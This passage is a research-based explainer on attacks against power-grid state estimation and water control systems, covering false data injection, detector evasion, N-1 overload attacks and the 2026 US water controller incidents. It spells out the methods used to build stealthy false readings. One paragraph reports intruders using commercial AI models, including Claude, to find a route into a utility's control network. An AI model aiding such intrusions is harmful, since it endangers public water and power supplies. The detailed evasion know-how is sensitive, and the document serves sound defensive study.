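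Ships have the same problem, even away from war zones. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes GPS interference on the night of 29 January 2026, as seven ships approached the port of Long Beach.

Power grids use satellite signals mainly for time. Some substations have instruments called phasor measurement units, which record the angle of the alternating voltage, meaning how far it has moved through its cycle at a given instant. Control centres compare these angles between distant sites, which works only if the sites' clocks agree. At 50 Hz, a full cycle of 360 degrees takes 20 milliseconds, so a clock error of 100 microseconds shifts the recorded angle by 1.8 degrees. Because the power flowing between two points depends on the difference between their angles, the control centre could see a change in flow that never happened,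 even if every voltage sensor was working properly. None of the disruptions described above involved a false clock.

### Signed messages can still be false

A signature proves which device sent a message and that nobody changed it afterwards, but not that the message is true. An attacker who controls an RTU can make it report 30 megawatts when the true figure is 40, and the RTU will sign the false reading with its own key. False data can also enter before the message is signed, without any break-in. A ship with a spoofed GPS receiver could sign and broadcast the wrong position, and a vehicle can send a traffic light a properly signed report of something that is not there.

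Signing still limits what an attacker can do if each device has its own key. Someone who has taken over one RTU can then send false readings only in that RTU's name. To catch them, the control centre has to compare them with readings from a source the attacker does not control, such as a meter at the other end of the same power line.

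## False meter readings in the power grid's state estimate

State estimation compares readings from across a whole grid. Because the laws of physics link those readings, a single false one usually conflicts with the rest and sets off an alarm. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) found in *False data injection attacks against state estimation in electric power grids* that an attacker can avoid this alarm by changing several readings in the right proportions. The estimate then moves to a wrong value, but the readings agree with one another as well as they did before.

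### How the estimate is calculated

The state of a grid is the voltage at every bus. A bus is a point, usually inside a substation, where lines, generators or customers connect. Each alternating voltage has a magnitude and an angle. Control centres calculate both with nonlinear equations, but a simpler linear model that keeps only the angles is enough to show how the attack works. In that model, the power flowing along a line is proportional to the difference between the angles at its two ends.

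The model is

*z* = *Hx* + *e*

where *z* is the list of meter readings, *x* is the list of unknown angles and *e* is the small random error in each reading. *H* is a table of numbers, or matrix, with one row for each meter. Multiplying it by a state gives the readings that the meters would show in that state if they were perfect. Its entries depend on how the lines are connected and on their electrical properties.

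A grid has more meters than unknowns, so normally no state fits every reading exactly. The least-squares method picks the state that makes the squared differences between the actual and predicted readings add up to as little as possible, giving more weight to the more accurate meters. If *W* holds the weights, the estimate is

*x̂* = (*H*ᵀ*WH*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*Wz*

The remaining differences, *r* = *z* − *Hx̂*, are called the residual. The software raises an alarm if the residual is larger than meter noise can plausibly explain. Engineers set the threshold so that noise alone rarely triggers the alarm, for example 5 percent of the time.

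Suppose three buses form a triangle, and the angle at one of them is fixed at zero as a reference. That leaves two unknowns, *x*₁ and *x*₂. Meter 1 measures the flow from bus 1 to the reference bus, meter 2 the flow from bus 2 to the reference bus, and meter 3 the flow from bus 1 to bus 2. In convenient units, the rows of *H* are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1), so the meters should read *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₁ − *x*₂. If all three are equally accurate, the formula becomes

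*x̂*₁ = (2*z*₁ + *z*₂ + *z*₃)/3 and *x̂*₂ = (*z*₁ + 2*z*₂ − *z*₃)/3

Suppose the true state is (0.5, 0.2). Ignoring noise, the meters read 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, which are exactly consistent. If meter 1 develops a fault and reads 0.8, an error of 0.3, the estimate becomes (0.7, 0.3), for which the meters should read 0.7, 0.3 and 0.4. The residual is (0.1, −0.1, −0.1), and its length is √0.03, about 0.17. If noise normally produces a residual shorter than 0.05, the software will raise an alarm.

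### Why a coordinated change leaves no trace

An attacker who can alter two meters does better with smaller changes. Adding (0.1, 0, 0.1) to the true readings gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4. The estimate becomes (0.6, 0.2), which predicts exactly those readings, so the residual is zero. The first angle is wrong by 0.1, but meter 3 doesn't reveal the error because the attacker changed its reading to match.

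The same thing works in a grid of any size. The attacker chooses an error *c* to introduce into the state and adds *a* = *Hc* to the readings. The new estimate is

(*H*ᵀ*WH*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*W*(*z* + *Hc*) = *x̂* + *c*

because (*H*ᵀ*WH*)⁻¹ cancels the *H*ᵀ*WH* in front of *c*. The new residual is

(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*

which is the old residual. In the example, *c* is (0.1, 0). Lowering the alarm threshold would not help, because the attack adds nothing for the test to measure. When Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, tried this on a standard 14-bus test grid, the residual changed by about 10⁻¹⁴, which is computer rounding error.

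The operator can block these attacks by securing enough meters. On the three-bus grid, securing any two will do this. Every hidden attack there changes the readings by (*c*₁, *c*₂, *c*₁ − *c*₂), and if any two of these changes are zero, the third must be zero too. For example, if the attacker cannot change meters 1 and 3, then *c*₁ = 0 and *c*₁ − *c*₂ = 0, so *c*₂ = 0. Securing only meter 1 is not enough, because the attacker could still add (0, 0.1, −0.1).

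In general, the operator needs to secure as many independent meters as there are unknowns, meaning that no secured meter's reading could be calculated from the others. The 14-bus grid has 27 unknowns when magnitudes are included, so the operator would have to secure at least 27 of the 72 readings that Hoque and colleagues used. Real transmission grids can have thousands of buses. Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025) note in *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* that early defences took this approach, using tamper-proof devices and encryption at selected sites, and that the upgrades were expensive.

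### What the attacker has to know

The attack described so far requires the attacker to know *H*, which means knowing the connections and electrical properties of every relevant line. It also relies on the linear model. Hoque and colleagues point out that false readings designed with that model generally leave a residual in the nonlinear estimator that operators use. An attacker who knew the full equations could avoid this by choosing a false state and reporting the readings that state would produce.

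Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, describe the physically possible sets of readings as a curved surface inside the much larger space of all sets of readings. The residual measures how far the actual readings are from that surface, so an attacker can move them along the surface without changing the residual. An attacker without a map of the grid can learn the surface's approximate shape from past readings. Xiao and Weng did this on test grids of 14 to 200 buses, using a neural network designed around the general form of the power-flow equations. Their past readings were simulated, with demand based on real consumption.

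### Learned detectors and how attackers evade them

A false state can be physically possible but unlikely. For example, it might show demand doubling in an office district at three in the morning while demand falls by the same amount in the suburbs. The residual test does not detect this because the readings are consistent. A neural network trained on normal readings and simulated attacks may flag it, without the operator having to replace field equipment. Researchers began adding learned detectors for these reasons, and some also identify which readings are false.

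However, every choice of *c* passes the residual test, so the attacker can search for one that also gets past the detector. If the detector flags the shift (0.1, 0) in the three-bus grid, the attacker can try others, such as (0.1, 0.02) or (0.09, −0.01). Each leaves the residual unchanged and still makes the first angle wrong by about 0.1. This is a form of evasion, like altering a photograph to deceive an image classifier, except that the attacker has to keep the readings physically consistent, whereas any pixel in a photograph can be changed.

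In *LESSON* (2024), Tian, Shen and colleagues tested such searches against detectors that locate false readings. Their attacker knew both the grid and the detector. All four versions of the attack succeeded every time on a 118-bus grid, and the hardest version succeeded more than 60 percent of the time on grids of 14 and 30 buses. These tests used the linear model, and the same attacker would probably be less successful against a nonlinear estimator.

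Published accuracy figures can also overstate how well detectors work. Hoque and colleagues trained a detector on recorded grid data that included several kinds of attack. When they shuffled the records before splitting them into training and test sets, the detector scored 0.96 out of 1. When they trained it on earlier records and tested it on later ones, as an operator would have to, the score fell to 0.88. Shuffling puts nearly identical records into both sets, which makes the test too easy.

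Monitoring network traffic also does little to catch false values. On real substation traffic, the team's traffic-based detector caught 87 to 98 percent of attacks that changed the pattern of communication, but only 11 to 35 percent of those that changed only the values inside normal messages. The detector tracked which devices were communicating, how often and with what type of message, and a false value changes none of these.

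Another approach is to look for sudden changes in the estimate. An attacker can evade this test by introducing the error slowly, so that it resembles ordinary drift in demand. Hoque and colleagues found that comparing each estimate with the grid's usual range of states worked better. On a 118-bus grid, this method detected every attack that moved the state by at least 0.05 degrees per step. At 0.02 degrees per step, it detected 48 percent of attacks, while the test for sudden changes detected 14 percent.

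### An attack learned from a few sensors

Most studies assume the attacker has access to far more of the grid than a real intruder probably would. Islam, Kurban and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this in *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN*. Their attacker has no map of the grid, no line data and no access to the detectors, and can read and alter only compromised sensors.

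The attack uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator produces false readings, the critic learns to distinguish them from real ones, and the false readings become more realistic as training continues. Before this training, the attacker fits two approximate physical rules to past readings. One relates real power to voltage angle, and the other relates reactive power, which flows back and forth without delivering energy, to voltage magnitude. The training then penalises the generator for changes that break these rules.

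The researchers tested the attack on a simulated 300-bus grid, using a year of hourly demand from PJM divided among the buses according to invented local patterns. The grid had sensors at 87 buses, and the attacker controlled 9, 26, 52 or all 87 of them. On average, 84.28 percent of the false readings evaded ten learned detectors, each adjusted to raise false alarms about 5 percent of the time. The best of the seven other attacks, which used a surrogate detector that the attacker had trained, reached 57.08 percent. The new attack also got past the two standard residual tests more than 83 percent of the time.

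The detectors had trained on examples of all eight attacks, including the new one, so unfamiliarity does not explain the result. Part of the new attack's lead over the next most successful one, the surrogate-based attack, comes from how the two were built. The surrogate-based attack changed the readings for power entering or leaving each bus but not those for flows on the lines, so the readings no longer agreed with each other. It evaded one ordinary neural network 90 percent of the time, but only 12 percent of the time when the same network also checked physical consistency. The new attack still evaded the strongest detector with such a check 73.8 percent of the time.

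The false readings caused the state estimate to place demand at the wrong buses. The absolute errors in estimated demand at individual buses added up to 22 percent of total demand, or about 4.1 gigawatts. This sum counts each misplaced megawatt twice, once where it disappears and once where it reappears, so about 11 percent of demand appeared to have moved. The estimate of total demand was off by an average of only about 15 megawatts in either direction.

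Even the smallest version of this attack requires control of nine substations at once, including both the RTU and the phasor measurement unit at each. That is difficult but possible. The attacker in Poland reached the RTUs at about 30 smaller sites in one day, although without falsifying their readings.

### Changing the target and looking for missing noise

An attacker needs accurate knowledge of a detector to evade it. Chen and colleagues propose replacing the single detector with a pool of ten neural networks that vote, and renewing the pool at intervals so that the attacker's knowledge goes out of date. The operator creates the networks by randomly altering copies of a base model and retraining each on different data. False readings designed to get past the base model are unlikely to get past most of the altered copies. On a 14-bus grid, the pool detected up to 94.2 percent of attacks.

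The operator can also use devices on some transmission lines to adjust their reactance, which determines how much power flows for a given difference in angle. This changes *H*, so an attack designed for the old *H* no longer matches the grid. Suppose the operator changes the line between buses 1 and 2 so that meter 3 reads 1.2 times (*x*₁ − *x*₂). An attacker who doesn't know this still adds (0.1, 0, 0.1), but a hidden attack now requires (0.1, 0, 0.12). The mismatch leaves a residual of about 0.01.

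That is well within the noise of 0.05 assumed earlier, so small adjustments do little by themselves. On the 14-bus grid, they exposed 9 percent of attacks. Larger adjustments exposed more than 99 percent but raised the cost of generation by 1.6 percent, because the power no longer took the cheapest routes. Combining small adjustments with a pool of retrained detectors also exposed more than 99 percent and raised the cost by only 0.1 percent.

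Chen and colleagues compared this defence with four whose settings stay fixed, none of which detected any of the attacks. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the attacker knew the current settings of the fixed defences but only the old settings of the changing one. The changing defence is designed to keep the attacker's knowledge out of date, so it will fail if the attacker can learn the new settings before the next change. The researchers cite earlier work suggesting that changing the settings every few hours is frequent enough.

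Liu, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*, found a simpler test for one kind of attack. Real meter readings always contain small random errors. A neural network that learns to reproduce readings tends towards their average and leaves this noise out, so its readings fit together too well. The standard test sums the squared differences between the readings and their estimated values, scaled by each meter's expected noise. On a 14-bus grid, the typical total was 40 for real readings but between 2 and 10 for false ones. The usual alarm sounds only when the total is too high, so its detection rate was at most 5 percent for each of three such attacks. Adding an alarm for totals that were too low raised detection to between 89 and 99 percent, with false alarms at about 4 percent.

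This takes almost no extra computation, since control centres already calculate the total. It works less well when the noise does not follow a bell curve or when errors at different meters are related. In those conditions, it detected one attack on the 14-bus grid 70 to 88 percent of the time. Liu, Wu and Liu did not test attackers who know about the alarm and try to restore the missing noise.

The test applies to attacks that replace real readings with generated ones. The original attack adds *a* = *Hc* to real readings and leaves their noise in place, so the total stays normal. The GAN of Islam and colleagues also adds its changes to real readings and may escape the test for the same reason, although neither team checked this.

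The studies differ in what they assume about the attacker:

| Study | What the attacker knows | What the attacker can change |
|---|---|---|
| Liu, Ning and Reiter | The linear model of the grid, *H* | Every meter that the chosen error affects |
| Tian and colleagues | The grid model and the detector | The meters used in the original attack |
| Chen and colleagues | The grid model and base detector, before the latest change | Readings affecting up to half of the unknowns |
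| Liu, Wu and Liu | Past readings, but no grid model | All readings |
| Islam and colleagues | Past and present readings from compromised sensors only | 10 to 100 percent of the sensors |

No defence in the table has been shown to work against all of these attackers, and detection rates from different rows are not comparable. Operators have an advantage over an outsider because they have an accurate map of the grid. *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) uses this map to look for inconsistencies around the loops that the lines form. If the attacker and the detector both learn only from the same readings, the detector does not have this advantage.

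### From a false estimate to an overloaded line

A wrong estimate does damage only when somebody acts on it. In these studies, the damage usually comes from a load redistribution attack, which makes demand appear lower in one place and higher in another while leaving the total unchanged. The control centre then instructs power stations to match the false pattern of demand. Total generation still equals total demand, so the grid's frequency stays normal and operators get no warning from it.

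Operators keep a safety margin against overloads. Under a rule called N-1, they run the grid so that losing any one line or generator does not overload anything else, as with the three lines that each carried 30 megawatts. *Revealing Vulnerability of N-1 Secure Power Systems to Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2022) shows how false data could use up this margin without the operators noticing.

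In a three-bus example, a cheap generator at bus 1 produces 430 megawatts (MW). Local customers use 200 MW, and the other 230 MW leaves on two lines, one to bus 2 and one to bus 3. If either line fails, the other can carry all 230 MW. The attacker then makes demand at bus 1 appear to be 260 MW, and demand at bus 3 appear 60 MW lower than it is. The control centre responds by raising the cheap generator's output to 490 MW and reducing output at bus 3. It calculates that 230 MW is still leaving bus 1, but 290 MW actually is.

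Nothing has failed yet, but if the line from bus 1 to bus 2 is now cut, the line to bus 3 has to carry all 290 MW and overloads. The operators could still prevent a second failure by reducing the generator's output, so the attacker has to hide the overload as well. In the example, a second set of false readings shows both lines in service with moderate flows. The operators therefore don't reduce the output, and protective equipment disconnects the overloaded line.

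This concealment is essential because, as Zhou and colleagues note, load redistribution alone cannot hide an overload, and operators could probably detect and relieve one before the protection acted. Earlier studies had assumed that nobody would intervene.

### When an overload becomes a cascade

Zhou and colleagues also simulated the attack on larger grids. In the 14-bus grid, they let the attacker falsify demand at each bus by up to 30 percent and physically disconnect one line. Flow on a second line rose to 73 MW, which is 122 percent of its 60 MW limit. They treated any line at 120 percent or more of its limit as certain to trip, so this line tripped, and its loss overloaded two more lines. That could start a cascade, although the simulation did not follow it as far as a blackout.

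The outcome depended on how heavily loaded the grid was, so false data that was harmless on a mild night could be dangerous on a cold evening. With total demand at 200 MW, the second line stayed within its limit on average unless the attacker could falsify demand by more than 20 percent, and even 30 percent did not make a trip certain. At 300 MW, falsifying demand by 10 percent was enough to overload the line, and 25 percent made a trip certain. In a 118-bus grid, one line was carrying 292 MW of its 300 MW limit before the attack, and it became overloaded in all six of the most damaging cases.

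The attack on the 14-bus grid needed false demand readings at only four buses. But it also needed matching false flow readings for lines across the grid, knowledge of how the grid is connected, and someone to cut the right line at the right time.

Another team's results depended heavily on how realistically it modelled the operators' response. In *Vulnerability Assessment of N-1 Reliable Power Systems to False Data Injection Attacks*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) reported that false data could cause overloads after a line failure on an artificial 2,000-bus model of the Texas grid. They were more sceptical in *N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks to Cause Physical Consequences* (2020), which showed that attacks planned with a simplified model of dispatch fail on grids that follow the N-1 rule, because the control centre does not respond as the attacker expects.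 They then searched for the worst possible attack using an accurate model, and found that to do harm the attacker had to control a large share of the measurements and also physically cause an outage. They concluded that such an attack is conceivable but would take "an extremely sophisticated attacker".

Zhou and colleagues do not really contradict this, since their attack also includes a physical outage. The two teams differ mainly in how likely they think such an attacker is. Islam and colleagues, who studied learned attacks, gave their attacker realistic access but did not simulate the dispatch that would follow, so their study does not show whether the false readings would overload any line. The studies that do find an overload assume an attacker who knows the grid well enough to choose a target.

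A cascade can spread further when operators lose an accurate picture of the grid. In August 2003, several high-voltage lines in Ohio touched trees and tripped, even though they were not overloaded. According to *Cyber Attacks on Power Grids* (Subramaniam Rajkumar, Stefanov and colleagues, 2023), a software bug had disabled the alarms in the local grid company's control room, so the operators did not know that they needed to act. More than 400 lines and 531 generating units eventually tripped, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. Zhou and colleagues set out to create the same combination of physical failures and operators who did not know about them, although in 2003 there was no attacker, and the operators were missing alarms rather than receiving false readings.

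Other sources of information could also expose the attack. Zhou and colleagues assume that the control centre receives no report that the line has been cut, but equipment at both ends of a line normally reports when a breaker opens. Neighbouring grid companies or power station staff may also notice a change in their own readings and telephone the control centre. A demand forecast could reveal the false data too, but only if it is local. A regional forecast would match the false data because the attacker left the total unchanged, whereas a forecast for bus 1 would show 200 MW where the estimate showed 260.

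## Water systems: the controller attacks of 2026 and detectors that can be misled

In late July 2026, attackers struck more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota and others elsewhere in the United States. They connected to controllers that were open to the internet, changed the settings and locked the owners out. This required none of the detailed knowledge needed to falsify a power grid's state estimate. A subtler attacker could instead disrupt a system by falsifying readings, because the reported level of one tank often controls a pump several kilometres away. Researchers have shown that such an attacker can also hide the attack from a learned detector.

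### A stopped pump in Braham

On the morning of 27 July, an operator in Braham, a Minnesota city of about 1,700 people, found that the pump at the city's water treatment plant was not working. Crews took the plant offline while they looked for the cause, according to NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*. The city drew on water stored in a local tank and asked residents to use less. Workers then took manual control of the pump and restored the flow within a couple of hours.

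According to IBTimes UK's *Minnesota Water Systems Targeted in 'Coordinated Cyberattack'*, the city announced at about 9:34 a.m. that the plant was offline for an unknown reason, and at 11:25 a.m. that a cyberattack was the cause. The attackers shut down the controls for the well and the plant but did not damage equipment or affect water quality. At least four other communities had the same failure.

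Other places had milder trouble. The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026) describes communication failures in Plymouth at two water towers and several sewage pumping stations, which staff ran by hand. South St. Paul and Maple Plain lost some automatic controls but kept services running. In Michigan, nine systems reported attacks and none reported harm to public health, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity*. Clayton County, outside Atlanta, issued a brief boil-water notice after a pump station failed overnight.

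*Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a public notice from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency, describes how attackers connected remotely to two older models of PLC made by Rockwell Automation. They changed the devices' network addresses and set new passwords, so staff could no longer see or control the equipment connected to the PLCs. Some utilities reported flooding and others lost pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. The harm depended on whether the PLC ran equipment or only monitored it, and on whether staff could switch to manual operation.

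### The official count and the suspected attackers

By 30 July, utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents to the FBI. Sources later told CBS News that the number of states was at least 12 (*At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*). According to CISA guidance published in August and quoted in Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks*, attackers targeted more than 100 internet-exposed systems in the water sector in July. This is the latest official figure, and it is a count of targets, not outages. Some news reports gave the figure as 100 utilities, but an internet-exposed system may be a single device, and one utility can have several.

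Minnesota's IT agency called the attacks coordinated because their timing and methods were similar, but could not yet tell whether one group was behind all of them. Federal officials had not formally linked them to Iran by 19 August, according to Reuters' *US warns Siemens devices can be hacked*, and President Trump had said on 31 July that he did not believe Iran was involved. On 24 November, NPR's *The U.S. government is investigating Iranian ties* (2026) reported that US officials and cybersecurity experts believed Iranian hackers were responsible for the summer's attacks on water systems. This attribution is weaker than the formal statements in which Britain and the European Union blamed Russia for the Polish attacks.

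EPA (2026) and three other agencies had warned in April that hackers affiliated with Iran were disrupting control equipment at water systems, and the government expanded the warning four days before the Minnesota attacks. The Hacker News reported that investigators saw attackers in the earlier campaign alter the data on operators' screens and disable shutdown and alarm functions. Officials have not publicly connected the two campaigns.

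### Why so many towns failed at once

The towns had a common weakness, but the attacks on them were not a cascade. No pipe joins Braham to Clayton County, and nothing in the public record suggests that an attacker used one town's network to enter another's. If Braham had protected its controller, South St. Paul would still have been exposed.

The weakness was mostly in how the controllers were connected. Many were attached directly to cellular modems, with no firewall or gateway between them and the internet (Paganini, 2026, *CISA Warns Water Utilities*). The FBI and EPA found that outside firms had provided similar network set-ups to several of the victims, so an installer may have repeated one bad design across many towns. CISA (2026) warned that operators, vendors or installers may have added modems that appear in no records and that routine security scans miss, so an owner may not know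 about the connection.

It is harder to rule out that the attack spread within a single utility. At least one organisation found altered PLC programs at several of its sites. The notice does not say whether the attackers moved between sites or reached each one from the internet, but it advises victims to check other connected devices.

The FBI and EPA recommend taking controllers off the internet, using unique passwords and turning the key switch on a PLC to the "run" position, which blocks changes to its program and configuration. Staff should inspect the program before they turn the key, because the switch would also lock in any malicious program already there.

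The notice also suggests moving modems to a private mobile network. As in Poland, such a network could let an attacker move from one town's devices to another's, unless the network's operator isolates the devices from one another.

Some operators avoid the problem by staying disconnected. Brandon Huston, of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association, told NPR that he had kept remote technology out of his wastewater system because it takes time, money and expertise to keep secure.

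Suppliers can also be a shared weakness. In August, attackers leaked nearly 850,000 files from Micro-Comm, which supplies control systems to water utilities. According to SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA*, a ransomware group that claims to work for profit took responsibility. A security executive quoted in the article warned that the files included customers' configurations and system designs, which could help someone attack many utilities that use the same products.

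In a similar case at sea, NPR reports that up to 50 commercial ships may have been compromised through known flaws in one make of firewall. A US official said that the intruders then moved from the ships' office computers to the networks that control physical equipment. The attack reached multiple ships because they shared a weakness, and it spread within each ship because access to one network let the intruders into another.

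### AI as the attackers' tool

On 19 August, five US agencies warned of an active threat to Siemens S7 controllers, which water plants and many other industries use. NSA (2026) describes attackers who were studying these controllers and developing ways to attack them, using AI-generated scripts disguised as monitoring tools. According to Reuters, the agencies said AI dramatically reduced the time and expertise needed. The advisory did not identify the attackers. The July outages that the FBI described involved Rockwell controllers, not Siemens ones.

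Intruders used commercial AI models to attack a Mexican utility that serves the Monterrey region. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports that Anthropic's Claude identified a gateway to the control systems as a potentially critical target and searched for a route to it from the office network. The attempt failed, and the security firm Dragos found no evidence that the intruders had compromised any operational systems. Dragos also found that the models made known methods of attacking control systems much faster to use but invented no new ones.

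### A false tank level and a pump elsewhere

When a utility uses a learned model to check its readings, attackers can also target the model. To see what such a model has to catch, suppose a water tower supplies a town that uses 40 cubic metres an hour. A pump at a distant well can deliver 60. The tower's sensor reports the water level to the pump's PLC, which starts the pump when the level falls to 2 metres and stops it at 4. The tower has a floor area of 100 square metres, so the level rises by 0.2 metres an hour when the pump is on and falls by 0.4 when it is off.

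The true level is 3 metres, but an attacker alters the messages to show 4.5. The PLC stops the pump, as it should for a full tower, and the tower empties after seven and a half hours. If the messages show 1.5 metres instead, the pump never stops. A tower 5 metres deep then overflows after ten hours and spills 20 cubic metres an hour.

If a second pump draws from the tower to fill a tank on higher ground, that pump loses its supply when the tower runs dry, and the higher tank begins to drain as well.

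All this takes hours, whereas an overloaded power line can trip before anyone can respond. Stored water also keeps the supply running when a power cut stops the pumps. It lasts longer if customers use less. If the town in the example halves its use, 3 metres of water will last fifteen hours, which is why Braham's request to residents was useful.

Stored water helps only if someone knows there is a problem. Braham's operator could see that the pump had stopped. In the example, the screen shows a full tower and a pump that appears to be correctly switched off, so staff may not learn of the attack until customers lose pressure. Manual control also requires enough people. Cavendish, Vermont, has two water and wastewater operators, too few to run many pumps by hand at once. CISA reported that the July attacks had forced some utilities to operate manually for sustained periods.

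### How a detector learns what is normal

Much of the research on detecting such attacks uses data from BATADAL, the Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms, a competition held in 2016 and 2017. Its organisers simulated a town water network called C-Town. *PIA* (2026), which tests newer detectors on the same data, lists 43 signals: the levels of seven tanks, the flow and status of eleven pumps and a valve, and the pressure at twelve points.

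Competitors received a year of normal data, followed by two datasets containing 14 attacks in all, which lasted from 24 to 110 hours. Some attacks falsified the tank levels sent to controllers, as in the example above. Others changed the levels at which pumps start and stop, or switched pumps on or slowed them down. Most also hid their effects by replaying old readings to the SCADA system or shifting the current ones.

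Seven detection methods competed in BATADAL. *Breaking the Flow and the Bank* (2025) notes that the best was the only one based on a model of the network's hydraulics. BATADAL remains the most widely cited test of its kind, according to *AquaSense-ICS* (2026), but it is entirely simulated and has no measurements of water quality. A detector could score well on it and still miss an attack on chemical dosing.

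After the competition, two of its organisers, Riccardo Taormina and Stefano Galelli, proposed a detector based on an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. Its middle layer has fewer values than there are sensors, so it cannot copy every reading and has to rely on regular patterns, such as a tank's level rising while its pump is running. Because it trains only on normal data, it tends to reproduce abnormal readings badly.

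The detector measures how badly. If *dᵢ* is the difference between reading *i* and its reproduction, the reconstruction error for *n* readings is

*ε* = (*d*₁² + *d*₂² + … + *dₙ*²)/*n*

The alarm sounds when the average of *ε* over the last few time steps is above a threshold. Taormina and Galelli set the threshold so that 99.5 percent of the errors in the training data fell below it.

Suppose the detector watches the tower's level, the pump's flow and the pressure at the pump, all scaled from 0 to 1. The pump is off and the tower is draining, but the attacker reports a slowly rising level. The three readings are inconsistent, so the detector reproduces them poorly, with errors of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The mean squared error is (0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01)/3, or about 0.037, so the alarm sounds if the threshold is 0.01.

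To hide the false level, the attacker also has to report the flow and pressure of a running pump. If the detector's reproduction of each reading is then off by only 0.05, the error is 0.0025, too low to trigger an alarm. As in the grid, the false readings have to agree with the rest, but this detector learned which readings agree from past data, which an attacker can also record.

### Hiding an attack from the detector

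*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) tested how many readings an attacker would have to change to evade detection. The team included Taormina and Galelli, who had developed the detector being attacked.

The attacker in the study has already disturbed the pumps or valves and now wants to hide the results. They can intercept messages on their way from the PLCs to the SCADA system, where the detector is. The researchers compared three ways of altering the readings:

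- *Replay* sends readings recorded at the same hour on an earlier, normal day.
- *Search* requires full knowledge of the detector. The attacker finds the reading with the largest error, tries other values from its normal range, and repeats this until the alarm would stay silent.
- *Generation* requires no access to the detector. The attacker trains a separate autoencoder on intercepted normal readings and uses it to turn disturbed readings into normal-looking ones.

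The team recreated the BATADAL attacks without their original concealment, taking readings every 15 minutes. With nothing hidden, the detector flagged 60% of the time steps during the attacks, a recall of 0.60.

| Readings the attacker could change | Recall after replay | Recall after search | Recall after generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 43 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| 10 of 43 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
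| 25 of 43 | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| All 43 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Those from one PLC | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Replaying every reading hid the attack completely because the detector received only data from an ordinary day. Replaying just 25 readings made the attack much easier to detect than hiding nothing, because an earlier day's tank levels did not match the current day's flows. The search and generation methods avoided this mismatch by producing values that fitted the readings the attacker could not change.

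For the rows with 2, 10 and 25 readings, the researchers chose the readings that would help the attacker most. A real intruder has to work with whatever device they have compromised, so the last row is more realistic. Even replay worked well in that row, perhaps because the sensors at one site are closely related.

It did not work as well on real equipment. The team also used data from WADI, a small water distribution system built for research in Singapore, with 82 sensors in the part they studied. With nothing hidden, the detector's recall was 0.68. When the attacker controlled one PLC, replay lowered recall only to 0.64, but generation lowered it to 0.36 and search to 0.12. Search also lowered it to 0.12 with just four well-chosen sensors. An attacker who could neither read nor change anything beyond one PLC did less well, with generation lowering recall only to 0.45.

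An operator might still see alarms with recall this low. A 50-hour attack contains 200 time steps at 15-minute intervals, and a detector with a recall of 0.14 would flag 28 of them. One alarm may be enough if somebody goes to look at the tank. But recall is an average over many attacks, and some may have set off no alarms.

The researchers then ran the detector live on the WADI equipment and disturbed the process in five ways. The detector caught four of the disturbances, but none when the team simulated an attacker altering all the readings. The generator took about 5 milliseconds to produce each set of false readings, far less than the 10 seconds between samples. The generator also worked without adjustment against two other kinds of neural network, lowering their recall on the BATADAL data from 0.63 to 0.12 and from 0.67 to 0.18.

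### Newer detectors and newer attacks

Since that study, researchers have built detectors with larger and more complex networks, but these can still miss small changes. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) explains that a large network may be flexible enough to reproduce a slightly false reading as accurately as a true one, so the reconstruction error stays low. One widely used detector can perform poorly on attacks that stay within two standard deviations of normal data.

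The usual tests can hide this problem. *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) examines a detector for an industrial hydraulic rig with 17 sensor channels. The detector flagged 82.8 percent of random changes to a single channel. But in 64.7 percent of the combinations of channels and decisions examined, an attacker who controlled one to four channels could use small changes to alter a specific decision, such as whether the pump needs repair, without changing the detector's output.

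The attacker could scale and shift each of the four channels, which gives eight possible adjustments. If a detector makes only four independent checks, some combination of those adjustments will leave the results of all four unchanged, at least when the adjustments are small. The detector with the 64.7 percent figure made eight checks. When the researchers used all 85 available checks, they found no such combination.

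An attack that exploits a blind spot for small changes can still fail, because larger changes may set off the alarm. Two more advanced neural networks had no complete blind spots, although the researchers found at least 24 vulnerable combinations in each trained version. Their method can also help defenders decide which sensors to inspect. In ten inspections, it typically found four combinations that an attacker could exploit, while choosing at random found none. The percentages come from a rig and may not carry over to a water utility, but the same counting applies to any detector that makes fewer checks than the attacker has adjustments.

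An attacker may not need to change any values to mislead a detector. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) describes an attack on detectors that monitor industrial network traffic, in which the attacker changes only the arrival times of messages.

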